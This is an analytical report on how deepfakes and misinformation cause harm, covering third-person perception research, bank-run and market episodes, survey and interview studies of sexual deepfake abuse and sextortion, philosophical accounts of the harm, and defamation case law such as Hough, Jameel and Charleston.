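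Davison left open whether people overestimate the effect on others or underestimate the effect on themselves. This matters to the letting firm because, if clients underestimate how much the video has influenced them, they will tell the employer that they don't mind it and then gradually leave, and the employer's pessimism will prove justified. The bribery experiments give some reason to take this possibility seriously, since many viewers accepted that the confession was fake and still judged the official guilty.

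By 1999, all 45 articles that had tested the gap between self and others supported it, although it can reverse for messages that people are proud to heed, such as warnings about drink-driving. The evidence that people act on the gap is less consistent. People who see others as more easily influenced than themselves tend to be more willing to censor pornography or violent television, but researchers have not found the same for news and political material.

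### Worry about gullible strangers

Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, looked for psychological causes of public worry about misinformation. In February 2022 they surveyed 300 people in the UK and 302 in the US. Participants answered three questions about how serious the problem was and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that various people could identify false or misleading news.

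| Able to identify false or misleading news | UK average | US average |
|---|---|---|
| Myself | 5.14 | 5.13 |
| My friends and family | 4.18 | 4.17 |
| People in general | 3.47 | 3.27 |

Altay and Acerbi measured third-person perception as the difference between a participant's rating of themselves and the average of the other two ratings. Its correlation with perceived danger was 0.28 in the UK and 0.30 in the US. They tested four other predictors, including dislike of new technology and the belief that the world is dangerous, and none had a correlation above 0.17 in either country.

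The five predictors together explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in perceived danger. Because the survey was taken at a single time, it cannot show whether a low opinion of others causes the worry or the reverse.

Participants who had less confidence in people in general saw more danger, but confidence in friends and family made no significant difference. If employers think the same way, one who pictures "the public" watching the video will probably be more pessimistic than one who pictures the firm's actual clients, whom it may have known for years.

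Seventy-seven per cent of participants thought people in general were more vulnerable than they themselves were. They could all be less vulnerable than average if a small, very gullible minority raises the average, but they can't all be less vulnerable than the median person. Altay and Acerbi accept that some are correct about themselves, but think the pessimism about others is probably excessive, because people are fairly good at recognising false news in surveys and mostly avoid unreliable sources. Neither reason helps the letting agent much, because clients who get a video from an acquaintance have no publisher whose reputation they could check.

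In a second survey, Altay and Acerbi showed 599 people alarmist headlines about misinformation. For each extra point of perceived danger, willingness to share the headlines rose by about half a point on a six-point scale. The people most convinced that others are gullible may therefore help spread that belief. But Altay and Acerbi also cite research in which very few people shared the headlines they had said they wanted to share.

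In a September 2023 survey of 1,361 people in Switzerland, respondents rated the influence of deepfakes on their own opinions at 3.53 on average and on the Swiss population's opinions at 4.70. This third-person perception was strong, but it explained little of the support for regulating deepfakes. People who expected more influence on others were only slightly more likely to favour regulation, with a standardised coefficient of 0.07, compared with 0.27 for the perceived risk to the media. The survey is also weak evidence of how employers would behave, because respondents lose nothing by supporting a law, whereas an employer who keeps the agent risks losing clients.

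*Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a British survey, found that 90.4 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about the spread of deepfakes, while 5.7 per cent recalled seeing any of a selection of well-known political ones. The concern can still be reasonable, just as people can sensibly worry about burglary without having been burgled. But most people's idea of how others respond to deepfakes must come from something other than direct observation.

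### Harris on exaggerated reports of belief

News reports are one likely source of that idea. Harris (2024), in *Higher-order misinformation*, considers what follows if such reports overstate the influence of misinformation. He assumes, without arguing for it, that the sceptics are right about this. He calls the exaggerated reports higher-order misinformation because they encourage false beliefs about how many people hold false beliefs.

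His main argument starts from the premise that if many reasonably competent people believe something, that is some reason to think it true. Suppose a newspaper reports that 45 per cent of Americans believe that fraud distorted the 2020 presidential election, but most of the respondents who said so were only showing loyalty to their party or annoyance with the pollster. Readers who supported the losing candidate but had doubted the fraud story now have a new reason to accept it. As some of them do, the false report becomes more accurate.

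Survey answers can be insincere. Harris mentions Americans who told researchers they had drunk bleach to fight COVID-19. In later research, people who made this claim also reported having died of a heart attack.

One objection is that people who feign a belief will guess that others are feigning it too, and so will learn nothing from the poll. Harris replies that this would take remarkable sophistication, because they would have to recognise their part in a collective pretence that outsiders cannot see and scholars still argue about. Another objection is that supporters learn nothing new from the poll, because they profess the belief knowing that their side generally professes it. Harris replies that some profess it for other reasons, such as showing support for the candidate, and need not expect others to do the same.

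A false report of how many clients believe the video could hurt the letting agent. Suppose a client thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent insulted the tenants. The client also thinks there is a 0.6 probability that nearly half of the other clients would believe the video if the agent were guilty, and a 0.2 probability if not. A report that 45 per cent believe it then triples the odds of guilt and raises the client's suspicion to 25 per cent. Suppose only 5 per cent actually believe it, which the client would expect with probability 0.1 if the agent were guilty and 0.5 if not. An accurate report would then lower suspicion to about 2 per cent.

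The effect shrinks if the client knows that the others saw only the same clip, because their belief then adds little independent information. It disappears if the client fully accepts proof that the video is fake. Detection is therefore a good defence against the process Harris describes, but the employer could still dismiss the agent after reading that 45 per cent of clients believe the video.

### Warnings that raise the harm

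Harris's argument does not imply that every warning about deepfakes does damage. A notice can say that a video is fake without claiming anything about how many people believe it. If the notice adds that the video has fooled millions, and that number is too high, both readers' suspicion and the employer's forecast may rise. The firm's correction would do better to report, if true, that nearly all the clients have accepted the finding.

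General warnings, such as the claim that deepfakes are everywhere and nobody can tell them apart from real recordings, instead give viewers some reason to doubt every video. In the bribery experiments, a general warning lowered belief in both fake and real confessions, and Altay and Acerbi cite other research in which alarming accounts of deepfakes had the same effect. Harris's concern here is that people will explain away their opponents' views as products of deepfakes, which gives them an excuse to ignore good evidence.

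A general warning could still harm the person in a fake by making the employer expect more clients to leave. The letting firm with 100 clients dismisses the agent if it expects to lose more than 15 of them. Alarming press coverage might make the clients more sceptical, so that 12 would leave over a fake instead of 20. But the employer might conclude from the same coverage that the public cannot recognise a fake, and raise its forecast from 12 departures to 20. The agent would have kept the job before the coverage but would now lose it, although the clients have become harder to fool.

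A careful employer would realise that clients have read the warnings about synthetic media too. Third-person perception, the belief that others will be less careful than oneself, makes people more likely to overlook this. Researchers could look for this mistake by comparing people's guesses about other viewers with and without a general warning.

### Depositors who know the rumour is false

Banks are a harsher test of Davison's idea, because a customer who stays while others leave can lose money. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors with £1,000 each and can repay 20 of them at short notice. If more than 20 ask, it has to sell its loans cheaply, and those who waited get back only £600. Moving an account costs £5 in time and trouble.

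Suppose a fake video shows the bank's chief executive admitting that the bank is insolvent. One depositor knows that the video is fake and the bank is sound. If she thinks a run will happen with probability *q*, staying costs her £400 × *q* on average, while leaving costs £5, assuming she gets out in time. She should therefore leave if *q* is above 1.25 per cent. If only five of the 100 depositors believe the video, but 16 of the other 95 think there is a 2 per cent chance of a run, 21 people withdraw and the bank fails.

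The inequality has the same form as the employer's, but here the prediction can come true because people act on it. Depositors who flee a sound bank can make it unable to pay, whereas the letting agent doesn't become guilty when clients leave. Harris's prophecy fulfils itself by changing beliefs, but a bank run can happen without anyone changing their mind about the original rumour. As in global games, accurate private information does not prevent the run.

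Changing the payoffs works better than improving detection. If a guarantee scheme repaid a depositor in full after a delay that cost her £20, she would withdraw her money only if she thought a run more than 25 per cent likely. The British scheme has covered £120,000 per person at each bank since December 2025, up from £85,000, so most customers have little to fear from waiting. A central bank that publicly offers to lend a sound bank whatever it needs has a similar effect on customers with deposits above the limit.

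### The British bank poll

In February 2025, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a poll of 500 UK residents. The two organisations used AI to write false headlines and make fake websites and social media posts suggesting that customers' money was not safe. After seeing samples, 33.6 per cent of respondents said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2 per cent said they were somewhat likely to, according to Tech Monitor. Roughly 80 per cent said they were likely to share the material, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025).

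The answers are weak evidence of what customers would do. Respondents had to look at the material, whereas social media users scroll past most of what appears. Moving a salary, a mortgage payment and a dozen direct debits also takes much longer than answering "somewhat likely", and a real customer would probably hear from the bank, the regulator and the newspapers before finishing the move. Some respondents may have been thinking of changing banks anyway, so the percentages need a comparison group that saw nothing alarming.

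The pollsters estimated that £10 of social media advertising could move as much as £1 million of deposits. They combined customers' average deposits, the price of adverts and a guess at how many people would see them, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. Tech Monitor also gives a projection that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to move their money. If £10 buys about 1,000 adverts, the two figures imply that each person would move roughly £2,500.

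The weakest assumption is that 405 of every 1,000 people shown an advert will act on it. At that rate, £10,000 of adverts could drain £1 billion from British banks. If only one person in 1,000 acted, £10 of adverts would move about £2,500, and moving £1 million would cost £4,000. That is still cheap, so the concern may be justified, but the poll doesn't show whether a bank should expect 405 withdrawals or one for every 1,000 people shown the advert.

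The poll also doesn't show why people would move their money. Some presumably believed the posts, and others may have thought that their neighbours would believe them. Banks could reassure the first group by proving that the posts were fake, but the second group would need evidence that other customers were keeping their deposits in place or that their own deposits were safe even if others withdrew theirs.

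If the 60.8 per cent figure is an overestimate, publicising it is an example of Harris's higher-order misinformation. This is dangerous in a bank run, because a depositor who reads that three in five customers would withdraw their money has a good reason to withdraw hers first, even if she doesn't believe the rumour.

Regulators fear fast runs partly because of Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours in 2023. That episode shows how quickly depositors can now act, but not that fakes can start a run, since the bank had suffered real losses and most of its deposits were above the insured limit.

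### The fake explosion at the Pentagon

On the morning of 22 May 2023, an image that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. The image was probably AI-generated. Several accounts with paid verification badges shared it, including one posing as a Bloomberg news feed.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:06 | The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is up 0.02% on the day. The Dow Jones index begins to fall. |
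| 10:09 | The S&P 500 is down 0.15%. |
| 10:10 | The Dow is about 80 points, or a quarter of one per cent, below its level at 10:06. |
| 10:11 | The S&P 500 is positive again. |
| 10:13 | The Dow has fully recovered. |
| 10:27 | The fire department in Arlington, where the Pentagon stands, announces on Twitter that there has been no explosion. |

The S&P 500 fell by 0.17 percentage points. The index moves by about 1 per cent on an ordinary day, and if it moved at random, a typical three-minute change would be about 0.09 per cent. A fall of this size would occur by chance a few times a day. Some news reports put the drop at about 0.3 per cent, which would be much rarer. The evidence that the image caused the fall is therefore mostly the timing and how quickly prices recovered once people began to doubt the image.

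The fire department's correction can't have caused the recovery, because it came 14 minutes after the Dow had regained its losses. By then, many people online had already discredited the report by pointing out that the building did not look like the Pentagon and that nobody nearby had reported a blast at one of the most closely watched sites in the country. Traders could also see that the main news agencies were not confirming a blast.

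Traders can profit from this kind of checking. A trader who knew the picture was fake could buy at 10:09 and make a small profit by 10:11, and such purchases push the price back up. Nothing similar helps the letting agent, because the employer earns nothing by correctly believing the agent is innocent while clients are leaving.

The same trader might first have helped to cause the fall. Suppose she knows the image is fake but thinks there is a probability *p* that enough others will believe it to push the index down by 0.17 per cent. If selling and buying back costs 0.01 per cent in total, and the price otherwise does not change, selling is profitable on average when *p* is above about 6 per cent. She can have this reason to sell without knowing of any deceived trader, as long as she thinks it fairly possible that some exist or that others are reasoning as she is.

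### A false headline in 2025

A much larger episode occurred on 7 April 2025, when American share prices were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs. A false headline spread that he was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. The S&P 500, which had been down more than 4 per cent that morning, was up more than 3 per cent within minutes, then fell back after the White House called the report fake.

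The headline was plain text, so it was not synthetic media in the usual sense, and AI-detection software would have had no picture or recording to examine. It moved prices far more than the Pentagon image because it concerned what investors were already worrying about. A buyer could also have reasoned that even if the president was not considering a pause, the market's positive reaction might tempt him to order one. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause. Some buyers may therefore have acted on a false belief about what he had already decided but a reasonable one about what he would do.

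### Deceived traders and anticipating traders

Researchers cannot tell from prices whether sellers believed a fake or expected others to believe it. If a fake shows the Pentagon on fire, a trader who believes it may sell, then buy back on learning that it is false. Another trader may sell because she expects others to, then buy back when they have finished. Both produce a dip followed by a recovery. Programs that trade automatically on the wording of news posts may also sell, though it makes little sense to ascribe either belief to them.

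The speed of the recovery also does not show whether the sellers were deceived. Deceived traders could have discovered the truth in three minutes, or most sellers could have known it from the start.

Regulators' records link orders to accounts, so they would help distinguish deceived traders from anticipating ones. A trader who sold at 10:07 and had already placed an order to buy back slightly lower is more likely to have been anticipating others' reactions than one who sold and stayed out until the fire department's announcement. But a deceived trader might also place a buy order in advance, expecting the market to overreact to a real explosion. An investigator would therefore need evidence of what the trader knew at the time, such as a message telling a colleague that the picture was obviously fake and that it was time to sell.

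## Reports from people shown in sexual deepfakes or threatened with them

Share prices could not show whether sellers believed the picture of the Pentagon. The audience's beliefs are often clearer with sexual deepfakes. Many of the people who make, share and watch them know they are fake, so a detector would give those viewers no new information.

For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed 25 Australian adults in June 2024. Fifteen had appeared in sexualized deepfakes or been threatened with them, and ten had made them. Louis, one of the makers (participants' names are pseudonyms), said his friends were in awe of his work and asked how he had done it, so they clearly knew he had fabricated it. Luca made fake videos of male friends having sex with other men, as a joke for stag parties.

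Other makers wanted people to believe the deepfakes were real. After a break-up, Eugene set up dating profiles in his former partner's name and filled them with fabricated nudes, which he showed to anyone who got in touch.

PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes a survey of people who admitted making or sharing sexual deepfakes. Sharers most often said they did it for fun or as a joke, while makers most often said they were trying out the technology or showing off. But 26 per cent of sharers and 22 per cent of makers said they wanted to destroy the person's reputation. The true percentages may be higher, because perpetrators have a reason to call it a joke.

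### What people say they lost

Taylor was at work when people began to message her about an account in her name. It combined her own photographs with images of her face on another woman's naked body, and included a link with the claim that she had joined OnlyFans, a site best known for selling sexual content. The harm depended largely on what others might believe. A detector could have flagged the composite images, but not her own photographs or the false claim that the account was hers.

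Stella's former partner put her head on pornographic pictures, and she thought he meant to humiliate her in front of her family. Jesse, who made such images, sent some of a former partner to WhatsApp groups connected with their workplace and to one that included her adult daughter. These images can humiliate a woman even when the relatives and colleagues who see them know they are fake.

Flynn and colleagues concentrate on the forms of abuse and the motives for it, so their article does not count lost jobs or friendships. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) gives numbers on a related question, why young people think deepfake nudes harm the person shown. Thorn, an American charity that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024. It asked the 84 per cent who thought these images cause harm to explain why in their own words, and some gave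 several reasons. The last column of the table is this report's judgement about each reason and does not come from Thorn's survey.

| Reason | Share giving it | Would it remain if every viewer knew the image was fake? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional and psychological effect | 31% | Partly |
| Damage to reputation | 30% | Partly |
| People believe the image is real | 25% | No |
| Violation of privacy | 16% | Yes |
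| Effect on the person's future | 11% | Partly |
| Bullying and harassment | 9% | Mostly |

Only 6 per cent of the teenagers under 18 said someone had made such an image of them, so most of these answers come from people imagining the harm. They still suggest that young people see more to the problem than deception. Women and girls mentioned the person's future about twice as often as men and boys (13 and 6 per cent).

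Research on intimate images in general, including real ones, documents more concrete losses. *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations* (Eaton, Scott and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings of depression, post-traumatic stress and reputational damage that can lead to job loss. *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents* (Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review of 12 studies of minors blackmailed over intimate images. The effects ranged from anxiety to suicide, and some victims lost friends or had trouble at school or work. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *New research examines the impacts of sexual extortion on children under 18* also lists financial costs, stalking and physical assaults. These findings don't show how much a fabricated image harms someone when its recipients know it is fake.

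Knowing that an image is fake can also make people less willing to help. Of the 102 young people who told Thorn that deepfake nudes do no harm, 28 per cent said this was because the images are fake. According to Flynn and colleagues, the same reasoning kept sexual deepfakes out of the law on intimate images in England and Wales until 2023. Three of the 15 victims they interviewed tried to report the abuse, and the police took no action. Officers advised one woman to change her phone number and another to delete the photo. The women did not say whether the police took no action because the images were fake, but if so, a detector's report would not have helped them.

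### How observers judge the harm

Eaton and colleagues tested how people judge the harm of a nude image they know is fake. They showed each of 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia one AI-generated nude image of a Black, East Asian or white woman or man. Participants were asked to imagine that someone had taken a clothed photo from social media, used an app to undress the person and posted the result on the same platform. They then rated statements about harm from 1 to 5, such as that the person might feel sexually violated.

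| Group | Harm from creating the image | Harm from sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Image showed a woman | 4.17 | 4.22 |
| Image showed a man | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| Female participants | 4.23 | 4.28 |
| Male participants | 3.98 | 4.01 |
| United States | 3.96 | 4.00 |
| United Kingdom | 4.17 | 4.23 |
| Australia | 4.19 | 4.22 |

The differences are statistically reliable but small, and every group considered the harm serious. The victim's race made no overall difference, but Americans rated the harm of creating an image lower when it showed a Black woman (3.78) than when it showed an East Asian woman (4.05) or a white woman (4.11).

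Everyone in the experiment knew the image was fake, so the results do not show how much that knowledge reduces perceived harm. Participants may also have been thinking of other users of the platform, who might be fooled. However, they thought creating the image was almost as harmful as sharing it, which suggests that the audience had little effect on their judgement. But they had already read that someone had shared it, which may have affected both answers.

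The questions about blame show how a known fake can damage someone's standing. Participants rated statements such as that the person should not have posed for the original photograph, or gave up the right to object by posting it. Agreement with statements blaming the person for the image's creation averaged about 2.4 out of 5, and Americans blamed victims slightly more than other participants did. An employer who thinks this way can hold the image against an employee while accepting that it is fake.

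For *'It's still abuse'*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) surveyed 7,231 people in the same three countries using short fictional cases. They emphasise that judgements of sexual deepfakes depend on context, including who the target is and how people use the image.

### Having to deny a fake

*Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, by the philosophers Rini and Cohen, describes a harm that remains even if everyone accepts the victim's denial. In a political legend, Lyndon Johnson wanted to spread a rumour that his opponent had sex with pigs. Nobody would believe it, but the opponent would have to deny it. Rini and Cohen imagine the rumour as a deepfake that most viewers realise is probably fake. They laugh anyway, and journalists ask coded questions until the politician calls a press conference to deny it.

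Rini and Cohen call this illocutionary harm, after the philosophers' term for what a speaker does by speaking, such as promising or denying. They build on Rachel McKinney's work on extracted speech, such as false confessions made under pressure. McKinney argues that extracting a false confession is wrong even apart from the unjust conviction it leads to, because it overrides the person's control over what they say. Rini and Cohen argue that the politician suffers more than distress and some loss of reputation, because forced speech also injures people as speakers, as when the Chinese Communist Party under Mao made members write confessions of their political failings.

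A trusted detector could sometimes make the denial unnecessary by showing that a video is fake before anyone asks the victim. It would not help Johnson's opponent, whose audience already doubts the video. It also would not help in another of Rini and Cohen's examples, an imagined deepfake in which the actress Portia de Rossi announces that she is a lesbian. They set it in the years after a tabloid published genuine photographs of her with her girlfriend in 2001, when she avoided talking to reporters about her sexuality. A detector could show that she never said this, but reporters would still ask whether it was true. Someone in a sexual deepfake may face a similar problem if denying one image leads people to ask whether real ones exist.

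Staying silent can also harm victims. In Arbel's experiment on defamation, people who read that the law was strict were much more inclined to see a failure to sue as a sign of guilt, and an audience may see a failure to deny a fake the same way.

Rini and Cohen concede that rumours and forged letters could always do this kind of harm, but they argue that jilted lovers, rival colleagues and bored teenagers can now do it easily. The Australian interviews support this, as several people who had made the images said they were easy to create.

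Detection could largely prevent their third kind of harm. A person who sees a convincing fake video of their own past may begin to doubt their memory. In one experiment they cite, researchers doctored footage so that people seemed to have cheated at gambling, and those people were willing to confess in writing. Because the fake deceives the person it depicts, a detector that this person trusts may be enough.

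### Harm or authority

Rini and Cohen explain what is wrong with deepfakes mainly by what they do to people. Kirkpatrick argues that any such explanation is incomplete. One case in the argument is a secret deepfake that nobody will ever discover. In another, someone uses a body double to reshoot a pornographic film actor's real scene frame by frame, then adds the actor's face. The original is already public, so the copy gives no false impression of what the actor has done and reveals nothing new. Kirkpatrick thinks it still wrongs the actor, who never authorised this performance. If so, the wrong cannot be only damage to reputation or loss of control over private information.

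Carl Öhman, who devised the case of the secret deepfake, argues that it is wrong partly because of pornography's role in the oppression of women. Kirkpatrick accepts that this role makes many cases worse, but asks readers to imagine a rich, white, heterosexual man in the woman's place. Kirkpatrick expects most people would still think the man was wronged. On Kirkpatrick's account, any harms that follow from the unauthorised performance are secondary, like the damage a trespasser does after entering. There is no wrong if the person consents, so it is acceptable to use software to restore the voice of someone who has lost it to illness.

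One objection is that requiring permission would forbid too much, since people often use pictures of others without asking. Someone may show a hairdresser a stranger's photograph, or draw a politician as a cartoon. Kirkpatrick replies that an artist uses skill to interpret a person, while deepfake software processes the person's features to simulate them. This distinction seems weak, because a gifted painter could produce a nude of a neighbour that looked exactly like a photograph, and many people who object to a secret deepfake would object to the painting too. If they are right, the deepfake cannot be wrong because an algorithm made it.

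Eaton and colleagues also asked participants about the maker's responsibility, including whether creating the image was wrong. Agreement averaged more than 4.3 out of 5 for creating it and just over 4.4 for sharing it. These ratings suggest that many people condemn the making itself, although the experiment did not include an image that stayed private.

### Blackmail as a choice

A blackmailer who threatens to release a fabricated image offers the victim a choice between paying and taking the risk. Suppose that a stranger threatens to send a fake nude of a student to 50 of her contacts. If she refuses, the stranger will release it with probability *r*. If she pays, the probability falls only to *s*, because the stranger keeps the image. Let *B* be her loss from recipients who believe the image or act on what others may believe, and *K* the loss that would remain if everyone knew it was fake,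 including humiliation. On these terms, paying an amount *m* is worthwhile when

*m* < (*r* − *s*)(*B* + *K*).

Suppose *r* is 0.5, *s* is 0.3, *B* is $4,000 and *K* is $1,000. The student would then pay up to 0.2 × $5,000, or $1,000. Putting a price on humiliation is artificial, but it helps separate the two losses.

A detector gives the student no new information, since she knows she never posed for the picture, and it gives the blackmailer none either. It can help her only by reducing *B*, so the recipients have to see its finding and believe it. If three-quarters of them believed it and *B* fell in proportion, she would pay at most $400. If they all believed it, and all knew that the others did, she would still pay up to $200 because of *K*. A rule that made platforms remove the image quickly could reduce both *B* and *K* by limiting how many people saw it.

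Her decision also depends on what she expects the recipients to believe. If she thinks the detector will convince only a quarter of them, she will pay up to $800, so a demand for $600 will succeed even though the true figure is $400. Like the letting agent's employer, she can know the truth herself and still make a costly mistake about what other people believe.

She could write to all 50 contacts to warn them that a fake is coming. That would remove much of *B*, and the stranger might see no point in releasing the image. But she would suffer part of *K* for certain, along with the forced speech that Rini and Cohen describe, and people who might never have received the image would hear about it from her.

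If detection reduces what victims will pay from $1,000 to $200, a blackmailer who knows this can ask for $150. Fabricating another image costs almost nothing, so small payments from many people may be worth collecting. The threat becomes worthless only if victims have nothing to lose once recipients know the image is fake, or if victims realise that paying does not make release less likely, which can be true whether or not the image is real.

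### Whether anyone can simply deny it

Some people might hope that easily made fakes will end this kind of blackmail. Once everyone knows that an app can turn any photo of a person into a nude, recipients would assume that a nude of someone they know is fake. Victims could then call an image fake even if it were real, and threatening them would be pointless because blackmailers would expect them to refuse. A 16-year-old girl in Thorn's survey thought that the panic would end "as soon as everyone knows it's a deep fake".

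Her condition is hard to meet, because the victim must know that the recipients know, and in a school or workplace, the recipients may also need to know this about one another. A 15-year-old in the same survey thought that victims could not simply deny an image, because they had no way to prove it was fake. In autumn 2024, only 31 per cent of the American teenagers under 18 whom Thorn surveyed had heard the term "deepfake nudes". Some of the others may have known about the technology without knowing the term, and awareness has probably grown since, so the argument may be stronger now.

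Wolbers and colleagues surveyed 1,953 Australians aged 16 to 18 in mid-2024. Of the 220 who had experienced sexual extortion, about 91 (41.4 per cent) said the material was digitally manipulated. One in five of the 220 gave the blackmailer something. Giannini writes in *Young men increasingly targeted by sexual extortion* that speakers at an Australian conference said extortion of adolescents with altered images was increasing.

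These figures are inconclusive because the survey did not report how many of the people who complied had faced a manipulated image, and manipulation can mean altering a real nude as well as inventing one. About 71 per cent of the victims had also last experienced extortion more than a year earlier, when fewer recipients would have suspected a fake. Victims who had met the blackmailer only online reported manipulated material more often than those who knew the blackmailer in person (47 against 32 per cent), yet about 20 per cent of each group complied. This is indirect evidence that fabricated images have some force, since otherwise the first group should have complied less. However, blackmailers met only online also made threats more often, which may partly explain why the two groups complied at similar rates.

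The interviews by Flynn and colleagues include four cases in which strangers demanded money over fabricated images. One victim, Lincoln, refused to pay, and the blackmailer sent a picture to at least one of Lincoln's friends. A blackmailer may therefore carry out the threat even when there is no longer any money to gain. Another interviewee, Zara, had not returned a friend's romantic interest, and he threatened her, saying he could edit a photo and claim she had sent it to him. Even if the recipients had heard of deepfakes, they would have had to decide whether to believe him or Zara.

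In the Australian survey, blackmailers most often demanded more intimate material (43.6 per cent), and 15.5 per cent of the victims sent some, while only 5 per cent sent money. Of the 20 who sent money, gift cards or something else of value, 13 sent $50 worth or less. Anyone who responds to a fabricated image by sending a real one can't truthfully say that the new image is fake. If the blackmailer then threatens to share it, an accurate detector would make the threat worse by confirming to every recipient that the picture was genuine.

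## Court decisions on whether anyone must believe a defamatory fake

A person who loses a job over a fake can sue whoever made or published it for defamation, the usual claim for an injured reputation. The letting agent's claim would be difficult because the employer knew that the video was fake and most of the clients may have known it too. English and American judges have differed on whether an accusation can defame someone when the people who received it did not believe it.

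### What the person in the fake must prove

Open Casebook's *Defamation*, a teaching text for American law students, lists the usual elements: a false assertion of fact about the claimant, publication of that assertion, and resulting damage to the claimant's reputation. Publication means communicating the assertion to at least one other person, so a message to the employer alone would be enough. A realistic video can assert a fact without a caption, since a viewer who takes it for a recording will conclude that the agent insulted the tenants.

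Detecting that a video is fake helps most in deciding whether its accusation is false. American claimants generally have to prove falsity, and an examiner's report that the video is synthetic would provide most of that proof, though a defendant could still try to show that the agent had insulted tenants on some other occasion. In England the defendant has to prove that the accusation is true. In both countries, the report would leave open what the video meant to its viewers and what harm it did.

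American courts often take the meaning of "defamatory" from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. Under section 559, which the law professor David Anderson quotes in *Rethinking Defamation*, a statement is defamatory if it tends to lower a person in the eyes of the community or "to deter third persons from associating or dealing with him". The statement need only tend to have such an effect, according to the section's official comment, which Anderson cites. Whether it actually harmed anyone matters later, when the court sets damages.

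The definition's words about dealing fit the letting agent's case well, because the video deterred the employer from keeping the agent even though the employer's own opinion of the agent never changed. But judges apply the definition to the likely effect on an ordinary audience. In 1971 a Pennsylvania court, quoted in CALI's *Introduction to Defamation's Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)*, considered the impression a statement would naturally make on average people in its intended audience. The traditional English test, from a 1936 case, is whether the words tend to lower the claimant in the estimation of "right-thinking members of society generally".

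Harm alone does not make a false statement defamatory. Anderson gives the example of a false report that someone has cancer, which may damage the person's standing. A fake in which the agent announces a serious illness might drive away as many clients as one in which the agent insults tenants, but the agent would have no defamation claim over the fake about illness.

An older definition of defamation, from 1840, covers statements that expose a person to "hatred, contempt, or ridicule". People can ridicule someone over a video they know is fake, so this definition might cover fakes that deceive nobody. American constitutional law mostly prevents defamation claims over such fakes, because it is likely to protect satire and exaggeration that nobody could prove true or false.

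### Readers who know the accusation is untrue

In 1940 the English Court of Appeal decided *Hough v London Express*. A newspaper had described another woman as the wife of the boxer Frank Hough. His real wife sued, because people who knew her might conclude that she had been posing as Mrs Hough. She won, even though the witnesses she called had not believed this. Lord Goddard explained that words accusing a friend of disgraceful conduct defame the friend to the listener, although the listener does not believe the accusation and "may even know it is untrue".

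On that reasoning, the fake video defamed the letting agent as soon as the employer watched it, and the technician's finding made no difference.

The practical case for the rule appears in the Court of Appeal's *Jameel v Dow Jones & Company Inc* (2005). In March 2003 the *Wall Street Journal* website published an article about a list of alleged early donors to al-Qaeda, with a link to the list, which included the name Yousif Jameel. A Saudi businessman of that name sued in England. Dow Jones, the publisher, found that only five subscribers in England had followed the link. Two did not know Jameel and could not remember reading the name. The other three were his solicitor, a director of a company he had links with, and a consultant who had worked for his family's group for 17 years.

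English judges presumed that any libel damaged its victim. Dow Jones argued that this presumption violated the right to free expression when a publisher could show that there had been no damage. The judges disagreed, reasoning that if the presumption could be rebutted, each side would call many witnesses to swear that the article had or had not changed their minds. Even proof that the three associates thought no less of Jameel would not have rebutted the presumption.

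A court could still stop such a case, and the judges stopped Jameel's action as an abuse of process because so little was at stake. They said that the Duke of Brunswick's action would also be stopped today. In 1849 a court had let the duke sue over the sale of a single copy of a 17-year-old newspaper that libelled him, which his own agent had bought. After 2005, an English claimant could succeed even if nobody believed the accusation, but would probably fail if hardly anyone had received it. The letting agent would have been in a much stronger position than Jameel, because the accusation reached 100 clients and the agent lost a job as a result.

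### Faces on other people's bodies

The nearest English precedent for a labelled deepfake is *Charleston and Another v News Group Newspapers Ltd and Another*, decided in 1995 by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Anne Charleston and Ian Smith played Madge and Harold Bishop, a married couple in the Australian soap opera *Neighbours*. The makers of a pornographic computer game had put the actors' faces on the bodies of a man and a woman who appeared to be having sex. The *News of the World* printed pictures from the game under the headline "Strewth! What's Harold up to with our Madge?" The article beneath described the actors as unwitting stars of the game and condemned its makers.

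The actors sued the newspaper. They conceded that the publication as a whole was not defamatory, since anyone who read the text learned that the actors had not taken part. But they argued that "limited readers", who read only the headlines and looked at the pictures, would think worse of them, and that they should receive damages for the harm to their reputations among those readers. They lost before the trial judge and the Court of Appeal, and on 30 March 1995 all five judges in the House of Lords rejected their final appeal.

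Tan (1995), in *Libel cannot be based on just the headlines*, reported Lord Bridge's reasons. In libel, a publication has a single meaning, which is what an ordinary, reasonable and fair-minded reader would take from the whole of it. The jury must assume that every reader understood it that way, and neither side may call witnesses to say what they thought it meant. Allowing a claimant to divide readers into groups, each with its own meaning, would destroy that principle. Lord Bridge added that people who looked only at the headlines and photographs could hardly count as reasonable readers. He borrowed a phrase from an 1835 case in which the judge told the jury to take "the bane and antidote" together.

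*Charleston* therefore provides a legal test of disclosure. Psychologists count how many viewers a label persuades, whereas under the single-meaning rule a judge or jury asks whether a reasonable person who took in the whole publication would understand that the picture was fake. Suppose that 100,000 people see a page and 30,000 of them read only the headline. If the text is a sufficient antidote, the claimant recovers nothing, although 30,000 people may believe the falsehood. If it is insufficient, the jury must assess damages as though all 100,000 had taken the defamatory meaning, including the 70,000 who read the explanation. The rule spares courts a survey of readers, but it makes damages too low in the first case and too high in the second.

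Combined with *Hough*, it has the odd consequence that an unlabelled fake could defame a person even if everyone who saw it knew it was false, while a clearly labelled one might not, even if a third of the audience missed the label and believed it.

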